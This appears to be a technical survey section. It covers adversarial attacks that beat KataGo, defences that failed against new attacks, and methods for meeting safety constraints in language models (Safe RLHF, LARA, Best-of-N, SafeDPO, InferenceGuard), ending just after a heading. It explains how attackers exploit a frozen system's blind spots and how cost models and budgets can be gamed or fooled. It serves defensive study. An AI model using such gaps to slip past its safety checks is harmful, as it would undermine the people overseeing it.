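$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here *V̄*(*c*) is the average of the network's values for *c* and every position below it in the tree, π(*c*) is the policy's probability for the move, *S* counts the positions in a branch, and α sets the weight of exploration. On the opponent's turns, the walk minimizes the value instead. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the most-visited move.

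Suppose one of KataGo's groups is in danger, and KataGo can either defend it or take territory elsewhere. The numbers here are invented. The network correctly gives the defensive move a value of 0.95. Taking territory loses the group and the game, but the network gives every position on that path a value of 0.99 until the opponent captures the group, when the value drops to 0. If the search visits this branch 1,000 times and reaches the capture in 20 of those visits, the average value is 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97, so taking territory still looks better. The average falls below 0.95 only if more than 4% of the visits reach the capture.

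Until the search finds the capture, extra visits only repeat the same mistake. Averaging does not cancel the errors, because the network overrates all the positions visited so far rather than overrating some and underrating others. Once the search has found the capture, it returns there often, because it favors opponent moves with low values for KataGo.

KataGo's network misjudges circular groups, which are rings of connected stones around a smaller enemy group. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring and counts the same liberties again on each lap, which makes the group look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues broke such a ring by swapping the colour of a single stone. The change did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, yet many versions of the network evaluated the two boards very differently. Rings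 are rare in ordinary games, so self-play produced few examples for training the network.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues did not know about this flaw when they began. They trained a much smaller network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to beat KataGo but did not play Go well, and one of the researchers, a novice, easily beat the adversary.

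The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits. A version that simulated KataGo's search more accurately won 88% at eight visits and 8% at sixteen. Two passes end the game and the rules then give the true score, so the search had to look only two moves ahead to find the mistake.

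Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained again. The new adversary gives up most of the board and lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the loss only one move before the capture. These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

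| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human above 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits per move, about half of which ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At the largest budget, KataGo spent roughly 30,000 times as much computing per move as the adversary and still lost most of the games. With only 50 games each, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be.

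Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained with about half as much compute won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits. The attack also worked against a search budget 76 times larger than the 131,072-visit maximum KataGo used during the adversary's training.

The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without computer help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs that cyclic attacks can beat.

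### Replaying the lost positions

The adversary won less often as KataGo searched more, partly because its predictions of KataGo's moves became less accurate. It made those predictions as if KataGo did no search. When Wang and colleagues gave an older adversary an accurate simulation of KataGo's search, it won every test game. The falling win rates therefore don't show by themselves that search improved KataGo's judgement.

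To separate the two effects, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The adversary in these games was also an early one, which had trained against at most 256 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more visits in the same positions:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
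|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

When the test excluded the opponent's behaviour, search corrected most of the mistakes, but correcting eight of them took about 300 times the original search budget.

The final adversary's traps were harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits in each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

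They also counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games with the smaller search budget and 8.4 in 25 games against KataGo at ten million visits. If each player has three plausible moves at every turn, two extra moves increase the number of possible sequences from 729 for six moves to 6,561 for eight. Training against a KataGo that searched more had apparently taught the adversary to make its decisive move earlier, so that the search did not reach the capture.

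### Three defences in training

KataGo's developers tried to remove the flaw from the weights. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions that Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary could hardly win a game. After Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

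Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended network. The last column gives the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the computing used to train the defended network.

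| Defended network | Attack | Adversary's win rate, by KataGo's visits | Adversary's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, from a ninth round of attack | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
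| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

Training KataGo against known attacks gave it only narrow protection. In early 2024, the developers added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to 0% at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained a 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won most of its games again. To a human player, the new ring is the same trick and has the same defence, which is to capture the small group inside before losing the ring around it.

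The second defence automated this contest. In each round, a copy of KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the repaired copy. During repair, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, which preserved most of KataGo's ordinary strength. Even so, the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

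With enough search, each repaired network beat the earlier adversaries almost every time, but the adversary trained against the final network still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114. Repairing a known weakness therefore takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to cover unknown ones also needs the compute to find them.

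The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and did not decline as the program grew stronger. Most of the compute behind the 467% in the table went into the original adversary. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

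Changing the network can still reduce the damage. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, this reduced the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. However, these games came from a known attack, and KataGo had also learned to resist known attacks before new ones beat it.

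KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, such gains in ordinary play did not predict how well a network would do against a new cyclic attack.

### Which attacks survive more search

Search affects the gift attack and the strongest cyclic attacks very differently. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed lost survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

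Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of moves between the mistake and the loss. In the gift attack, this number is small and fixed, so a modest search reaches the loss. The adversary also has to get KataGo to search that part of the board enough to offer the stones, but not so much that it searches a few moves further. In a cyclic attack, the adversary can make the decisive move almost any number of moves before the capture, and the attack works better the less KataGo searches near the ring.

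Cyclic attacks can also weaken with more search. Between 512 and 4,096 visits, the win rate of the separately trained adversary in the table fell from 81% to 4%, and another adversary's fell from 91% to 5%. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the final repaired network only against these two, 4,096 visits would have looked like a nearly complete defence. Yet the adversary from the ninth round won 59% of games at that budget. All three had trained only against budgets of up to 512 visits, so the training budget didn't determine which attacks would still work at 4,096.

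More search makes KataGo stronger against any opponent, so a drop in an adversary's win rate doesn't by itself show that search is repairing the flaw. Tseng and colleagues therefore compare each attack with a baseline in which KataGo plays a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. They call a program robust in its use of inference compute if its results against an adversary improve at least as quickly with search as its results against the copy. Several of the defended networks met this standard against the weaker attacks, but none met it against its strongest adversary.

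### What carries over to safety constraints

Errors can spread in the same way through any search that scores its candidates with a trained model. In C-MCTS, for example, the critics could all make the same error about the rover's sensor.

Search is unusually likely to expose such a mistake in Go. The rules are exact, so the program can simulate every move correctly, and a long enough search must reach a capture or a final score. A search over a language model's answers has no such endpoint, because a cost model or a filter still has to judge the finished answer. In this respect, the results at ten million visits probably overstate how much search would help a language model.

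Go is harder in other ways. KataGo's policy and value come from the same network, so both can be wrong about the same positions. A chatbot's developers can train the safety model separately, on different data, which might help it catch the policy's mistakes. A chatbot can also refuse when every candidate looks doubtful, whereas KataGo must still move or pass. Neither advantage helps if the safety model confidently rates a harmful answer as safe, as KataGo's network did with its rings.

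Evidence from Go is also clearer than most evidence about safety, because nobody has to judge whether KataGo lost and a program gains nothing by being less robust. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that training a chatbot to resist attacks can make it refuse harmless requests. A chatbot's attack success rate also depends on who or what decides that an answer is harmful.

All these win rates also assume an opponent with a frozen copy of the system and hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to use against it. They are weak evidence about ordinary use, where rings are rare and more search reliably improves KataGo's play. For a safety constraint that has to withstand deliberate attack, the results suggest training new attacks against the complete system, with its search switched on, and repeating this test after every repair.

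## The same constraint met by fine-tuning and by sampling

Chittepu and colleagues compared fine-tuning and sampling as ways of meeting the same safety constraint, using the same language models. Their sampling method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), takes its objective from *Safe RLHF*.

### One problem and its solution

*Safe RLHF* starts from a strict rule: maximise reward while every answer the model could give has a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so the method limits the average cost instead. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model as it was before safety training, the problem is

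$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,y)]\le\tau$$

where τ is the budget. A multiplier λ again puts a price on cost, which gives each answer a net reward of *r* − λ*c*. For any fixed λ, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

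Here *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the net reward, which equals β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Putting that into the objective gives, for any policy π and a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

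The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

The target is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Nobody can compute it directly, because *Z* sums over every possible answer. Fine-tuning approximates the target by adjusting the model's weights until its probabilities are close to π_λ, after which one sample per query is enough. Sampling approximates the target by drawing several answers from π_ref and favouring those with a high net reward.

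### Finding the price of cost

Both approaches need the λ at which the average cost just meets the budget. *Safe RLHF* alternates between updating λ and updating the weights during training. Over three rounds, with new attack prompts added in the second and third, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Training with λ fixed, at seven values from 0.01 to 100, gave a worse balance of helpfulness and safety.

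LARA finds λ before deployment. It samples 20 answers from the reference model for each of 2,000 calibration prompts and scores them all once. For a trial value of λ, it weights each prompt's answers by exp((*r* − λ*c*)/β) and computes the weighted average cost. A binary search then raises λ if this cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under budget. The search works because the average cost under π_λ never increases with λ. Its slope is minus the variance of the cost divided by β, averaged over prompts.

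The search reuses the stored scores, so each trial takes only arithmetic. Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimate of λ approaches the true value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their error bound is too loose to be useful at practical sample sizes. Even if rewards, costs, β and the largest allowed λ are all 1, the error term for 20 answers per prompt is about 346, while an average cost between −1 and 1 can be wrong by at most 2. The evidence that 20 answers are enough comes from the experiments.

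A λ found this way can also be used in training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derived the same formula, computed λ from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and then fine-tuned the model with λ fixed. The calculation predicted the fine-tuned models' safety gains well, but the paper measured those gains with the same cost model used in training. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retrained models with the same code and evaluated them with a different cost model, which rated only 49.75% of the answers as harmless at λ = 2.

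### A three-answer example

Suppose the chatbot from the drain example can give only three answers. All the scores are invented, β is 1 and the budget is 0. As in Safe RLHF, a clearly safe answer has a negative cost.

| | Reward | Cost | Reference | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.546 | Best-of-4, λ = 0.546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 1 | −1 | 50% | 17.9% | 43.9% | 23.9% |
| Use one cleaner, then rinse | 2 | 0 | 30% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 76.0% |
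| Mix two cleaners | 3 | 3 | 20% | 52.9% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| Average cost | | | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Average reward | | | 1.70 | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.76 |

When λ = 0, the target distribution gives the dangerous answer more than half the time. A binary search between 0 and 2 starts at λ = 1, where the average cost is −0.51, so λ can be lower. At λ = 0.5, the net rewards are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards gives 2.24, 2.22 and 0.90, which normalize to 41.9%, 41.4% and 16.7%. The average cost is then 0.08, slightly over budget. At λ = 0.75 it is −0.29, and the search converges to λ = 0.546.

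With that penalty weight, the policy meets its cost limit exactly but still advises about one user in seven to mix two cleaners, because the negative cost of recommending a plunger offsets the positive cost of the harmful advice.

With the same λ, Best-of-4 ranks the mixed cleaners last, so it returns them only if all four samples give that answer, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. At λ = 0.3, the mixed cleaners would rank first, and Best-of-4 would return them 59% of the time. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so its output probabilities jump whenever two answers swap places, while the target changes smoothly as λ rises. Averaging over thousands of different prompts smooths out most of these jumps.

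Chittepu and colleagues call λ exact for methods that sample whole answers, including Best-of-N. Strictly, it is exact only for a sampler that draws from π_λ, such as one that picks among a very large number of samples with probability proportional to exp((*r* − λ*c*)/β). Always taking the top answer is a further approximation, which happens to err on the safe side in the example.

### How far Best-of-N moves from the reference model

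Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability that Best-of-N returns an answer *y*, assuming no ties:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

*F*(*y*) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) is the chance that it scores lower. From this they prove

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\;\le\;\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

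Earlier papers had used the right-hand side as the exact divergence. It is 0.64 for N = 4, 2.05 for N = 20 and only 5.91 for N = 1,000. The true value can be much smaller when a model has few likely answers. In the drain example, it is 0.52 for N = 4 and about 1.20 for N = 20, and it stops growing once Best-of-N nearly always returns the middle answer. The reweighted target at λ = 0.546 has a divergence of only 0.03 from the reference model. Best-of-4 could beat this "optimal" policy on both reward and cost because it diverged much further from the reference model.

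A small divergence is reassuring only if the reference model is already safe. The formula for π^(N) implies that no answer can become more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer once in a million samples, Best-of-20 gives it at most 20 times in a million. If the reference model gives it 5% of the time and the score ranks it first, Best-of-20 returns it 64% of the time, and the divergence is still within the bound of 2.05.

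Beirami and colleagues also compare Best-of-N with the reweighted optimum on a three-answer model of their own. The two methods produce different distributions, but at any given divergence from the reference model, their samples beat a fresh reference sample almost equally often. Best-of-N is therefore a good substitute for the optimum for reward, but its average cost can still differ, so a developer has to measure it.

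### Guiding one token at a time

Some samplers apply the score while the model is still writing. To draw from π_λ this way, a sampler would have to weight each possible next token *v* by

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,\text{text so far})\;\times\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over every way the reference model might finish the answer after *v*. That is far too many to compute, so token-level methods use a shortcut, and λ is then only a sensible setting with no guarantee about average cost.

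Chittepu and colleagues tested three such methods. ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on whole answers. PARGS trains a reward model on unfinished text, but assumes that the better of two answers also has the better opening words. CD-Q trains a critic to predict the expected score of the finished answer, and worked best of the three.

Even a critic that predicts the average net reward perfectly would not reproduce the target, because the exponential of an average isn't the average of the exponentials. Suppose β is 1, and one token leads with equal probability to a net reward of 0 or 4, while another always leads to 3. The exact weights are (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 = 27.8 for the first token and e³ = 20.1 for the second. The critic would give the first token a weight of only e² = 7.4 and so wrongly favour the second.

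### Forbidding every unsafe answer

SafeDPO uses the strict rule that Safe RLHF relaxed. Its target distribution gives unsafe answers zero probability and reweights the rest by exp(*r*/β). In the drain example, the plunger gets 38% probability, the single cleaner 62% and the mixed cleaners zero. Removing the dangerous answer lowers the average reward only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.62.

Kim and colleagues train towards this target without a reward or cost model. In their data, people have marked the more helpful answer in each pair and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the preference. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. The model then learns directly from the edited preferences, with an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. Deleting the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe worked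 far worse, because the training data then had no examples of a safe answer preferred to a more helpful but unsafe one.

The proof assumes that the reference model has some minimum probability of answering each prompt safely. It describes the ideal solution, so a real model trained on finite data can still give unsafe answers. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, all of SafeDPO's answers to the unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 3.2%.

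### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmful answers. Best-of-N drew 20 samples. The main comparison used 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen.

On Llama, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was the best sampling method. Best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless when trained reward and cost models scored the answers, and the two were comparable when a GPT model did. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q were safer than the original model but less helpful according to the reward model.

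To test the calibration, Chittepu and colleagues varied the budget for Llama:

| Budget | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

Best-of-20 sampling met every feasible budget, usually with a small margin. The required penalty weight rose steeply for the tightest feasible budgets, and no weight could meet a budget of −5, presumably because even the safest of 20 answers was not safe enough on average. Fine-tuning could meet tighter budgets because it can make rare safe answers common.

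Meeting a budget of −4 does not mean that the answers are safe. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels used in Safe RLHF, so a cost of zero does not separate safe answers from unsafe ones. They chose each model's budget according to what it could achieve, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. With λ = 0, Llama's average cost was already −3.50, yet a separate cost model scored those answers as highly harmful.

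### Why the evaluators disagreed

That separate cost model and the reward model used with it came from the Safe RLHF project. Their scores for Best-of-20 changed a lot with λ. The other judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and its ratings hardly changed with λ.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to how each judge rates helpfulness and harmlessness. Across all methods and values of λ, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 when they came from GPT and 0.13 when they came from the trained models. If a judge merges the two qualities into general quality, its scores will not show when a system trades one for the other. The low correlation fits *BeaverTails* (2023), which found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and whether people had labelled it safe.

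The GPT judge's instructions, which came from Kim and colleagues, probably account for part of the correlation. Under their harmlessness prompt, an answer should score higher if it follows the user's instructions, and an answer that is already safe should be made more helpful.

This doesn't make the trained models better judges, although Chittepu and colleagues recommend them. They learned from data that people had labelled under the same scheme as BeaverTails, so they may share blind spots with the models that guided the training and the sampling. Kim and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They judged Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with a reward model nearly identical to the one Safe RLHF had trained against. Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3, but other judges did not reproduce that lead.

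Five people also rated answers to 100 questions. They found 93.2% of Safe RLHF's answers and 94.3% of SafeDPO's safe, and about half of each helpful. For the model before safety training, they found only 43% of answers safe but 86.8% helpful. GPT-4, by contrast, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful. These results make Safe RLHF's lead over SafeDPO uncertain. Nobody has published a similar human test of LARA, so the evidence that it is close to SafeDPO comes only from automatic judges.

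### When prompts change, and when an average is not enough

A λ calibrated on one set of prompts may not meet the constraint on another. Suppose that with the chosen λ, ordinary prompts have an average cost of −1 and risky ones an average of 4. If 20% of the calibration prompts are risky, the overall average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, which meets a budget of zero. If 40% of real prompts are risky, the average rises to 1 and exceeds the budget, even though the model and λ are the same.

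To guard against an unlucky draw of calibration prompts, Chittepu and colleagues resample the prompts 10,000 times, compute λ for each resample and use the 97.5th percentile. This offers little protection against new kinds of prompt, because resampling only repeats the old ones. They describe the procedure as a heuristic and do not analyse it.

Safe RLHF has the same weakness, since it also sets λ on its training prompts. Sampling is easier to correct, because a developer who notices the change can collect recent prompts, score new samples and recompute λ, while a fine-tuned model has to be trained again. The 10,000 resamples took about two minutes. However, recomputing λ does not fix a cost model that is inaccurate on the new prompts, and drawing more samples then raises the chance of selecting a harmful answer that was wrongly scored as safe.

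Even a perfectly calibrated average can hide rare, severe failures, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Best-of-N reduces this risk on prompts that the model usually answers safely, but it must return one of its samples even when all of them are unsafe, and no value of λ helps in that case. If a jailbreak makes 90% of the model's answers unsafe, all 20 samples are unsafe about 12% of the time. At 99%, this rises to 82%. Adding a fixed refusal to the candidates would give the system a safe option, provided that the refusal has a higher net reward than the harmful answers.

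### When training becomes cheaper than sampling

Training costs a lot once, while Best-of-20 costs more on every query. SafeDPO and calibrated Best-of-20 performed similarly on Llama, so it makes sense to ask after how many queries SafeDPO becomes cheaper. The following estimate counts arithmetic operations and makes these assumptions:

- The policy, the reward model and the cost model each have *P* parameters. Reading or writing one token takes about 2*P* operations.
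- Training follows Kim and colleagues' settings: 27,000 pairs of answers and three passes over the data. Each answer, with its prompt, is at the maximum length of 512 tokens. That makes 83 million tokens.
- Each training token takes 10*P* operations: 6*P* to update the policy, 2*P* to run the reference model and 2*P* to recompute intermediate results, which saves memory.
- Answers in use are 300 tokens long, and prompts are short enough to ignore.
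- Suitable reward and cost models already exist, and so do SafeDPO's labelled pairs.

Training then takes about 829 million × *P* operations. Calibrating LARA means writing 40,000 answers and scoring each with two models, which takes 72 million × *P*. For each query, Best-of-20 writes 19 extra answers and makes 40 scoring passes, so it needs 59 × 300 × 2*P* = 35,400*P* more operations than a single sample. The break-even point is

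$$\frac{829{,}000{,}000\,P-72{,}000{,}000\,P}{35{,}400\,P}\approx 21{,}400\ \text{queries}$$

A chatbot that answers a million queries a day would pass this in about half an hour. The next table varies the number of samples, with the same number of answers per calibration prompt, and adds a training method that costs 100 times as much. The factor of 100 is only illustrative, not a measurement of Safe RLHF.

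| Training cost | Best-of-4 | Best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 123,000 queries | 21,400 queries |
| 100 times as much | 12.6 million queries | 2.3 million queries |

If the developer also has to train the reward and cost models, sampling would take more computation than SafeDPO from the first query, because training two models of this size on the same data would take at least 12*P* operations per token, compared with SafeDPO's 10*P*. Operation counts are only a rough guide to price, because hardware usually performs fewer operations per second when generating text than when training or scoring.

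The count toward the break-even point of 21,400 queries restarts whenever the safety limit changes enough to require retraining. A company that answers 5,000 queries a week and revises its limit every week would never reach that point, so sampling would cost it less. With a fixed limit, the same company would break even in its fifth week.

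## InferenceGuard: a safety budget tracked during generation

A calibrated λ keeps the average cost of a chatbot's answers within budget, but individual answers can still go far over it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a budget for each answer. Its method, InferenceGuard, tracks how much of the budget remains as the model writes and steers the search away from continuations that exceed it.

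### The remaining budget as part of the state

Ji and colleagues model answer generation as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward is given only at the last token, but any token can incur a safety cost, so the search can detect an unsafe answer before it is complete.

To this state they add one number, the remaining budget *z*. It starts at the full budget *d*, and a token with cost *c* changes it to

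$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

Dividing by the discount factor γ accounts for later costs counting less, so the same budget covers more of them. The example below uses illustrative costs, a budget of 1 and a γ of 0.9, and it counts each phrase as one step.

| Step | Text | Cost | *z* before | *z* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pour in drain cleaner | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | and wait ten minutes. | 0 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
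| 3, safe version | Then rinse with water. | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3, unsafe version | Then add a different cleaner. | 1.5 | 0.62 | −0.98 |

The harmless second phrase raises *z* because a cost at the third step is discounted to 81% of its original value. Ji and colleagues used a γ of 0.999, which makes this increase tiny.

When *z* reaches zero, a large penalty *n* replaces the answer's usual score. Ji and colleagues write the objective as a cost to minimise, so a finished answer's task cost is its reward with the sign reversed:

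$$\tilde c_{\text{task}}=\begin{cases}-r & \text{if } z>0\\ n & \text{if } z\le 0\end{cases}$$

The software uses a large number for *n*, which goes to infinity in the theory. If costs are never negative, *z* cannot rise above zero again, so nothing the model writes later can cancel the penalty.

This rule can choose a different answer than a λ penalty would. Suppose the budget is 10 and three answers have rewards of 9, 8 and 6 and costs of 12, 8 and 1. The budget rule rejects the first answer for exceeding the budget and picks the second, which has the higher reward of the remaining two. Ranking by *r* − λ*c* picks the second answer only if λ is between 0.25 and 0.29. A smaller λ selects the first answer, which is over budget, and a larger one selects the third, which is the least helpful, even though the second is also within budget.

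### A critic with two outputs

The search has to evaluate unfinished answers, so Ji and colleagues train a critic to do this. It takes as input *z* and the internal activations the language model has already computed while generating the answer. One output estimates the probability that the answer will finish with some safety budget left, and the other predicts its final task cost. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the models it guides.

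To create training data, Ji and colleagues sampled five answers to each training prompt from the base model and scored them. The critic learned to predict how an answer would end from every point in it. It learned only from finished answers, unlike the critics in C-MCTS, which learned partly from their own predictions. Because the critic has separate outputs for safety and task cost, a developer can change *n* without retraining it.

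The critic therefore predicts what the base model would write without guidance. If most unguided continuations of an opening exceed the safety budget, the critic may reject that opening even though the search could have completed it safely. The critic also takes one particular model's activations as input, so a different base model needs a new critic.

The search works in blocks of 32 tokens, up to a maximum of 128:

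1. The policy writes 128 continuations of the surviving partial answers.
2. A continuation gets the penalty *n* if *z* has reached zero or if the critic puts the chance of finishing within budget at 50% or less. Other continuations are ranked by task cost, using the critic's prediction for unfinished answers.
3. If every continuation gets the penalty, the policy samples again. This time it cannot reuse a token in a position where a failed continuation had it.
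4. The search keeps the best 32 continuations and starts the next block. At the end it returns the best finished answer.

If the second round of sampling also fails, the search continues with the continuations it has. The 50% threshold is crude, since an opening with a 51% chance of staying within budget can rank above one with a 99% chance if its predicted reward is slightly higher. Later blocks can correct this only if a safer opening is still among the 32 the search has kept.

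When a cost model can score unfinished text directly, InferenceGuard can check *z* at the end of each block instead of using the critic, or do both.

### What "almost surely safe" covers

Ji and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, and an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, that policy keeps its answers within budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. If a policy exceeds the budget in even one answer out of a billion, its expected cost is infinite, because a billionth of an infinite penalty is still infinite. A policy with a finite expected cost must therefore have zero probability of exceeding the budget.

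A supporting theorem about the critic's inputs shows that an optimal policy based on the model's activations is also optimal for the text itself. The theorem assumes that the activations contain everything needed to determine the costs and the next state.

For a chatbot, the assumption that a finite-cost policy exists is mild, because a policy that refused every prompt would satisfy it as long as the cost model scored the refusals within budget. But a search may not find a safe policy even if one exists.

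InferenceGuard only approximates the optimal policy. It samples from a language model that gives every token some probability, so all 128 continuations can exceed the safety budget in both rounds, and the search still continues with them. Even a tiny chance of this makes the expected cost infinite, so the theorem does not cover the system that Ji and colleagues tested. As with Best-of-N, falling back to a fixed refusal could fix this. Fine-tuning has the same limitation, because a model that samples from all its tokens always has some chance of writing any given text.

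The requirement that costs are never negative also matters. Ji and colleagues report only negative average costs for one of their two base models, so their cost model evidently gives negative scores. Suppose dangerous advice has taken *z* down to −0.3, and the answer then ends with a warning that scores −0.5. Unless the software counts negative scores as zero, with γ at 0.9 *z* becomes (−0.3 + 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.22, and the answer is back within budget with the dangerous advice still in it.

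Finally, the theorem defines safety by the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, that answer meets this definition, and even a perfect search could return it.

### Measured safety, reward and time

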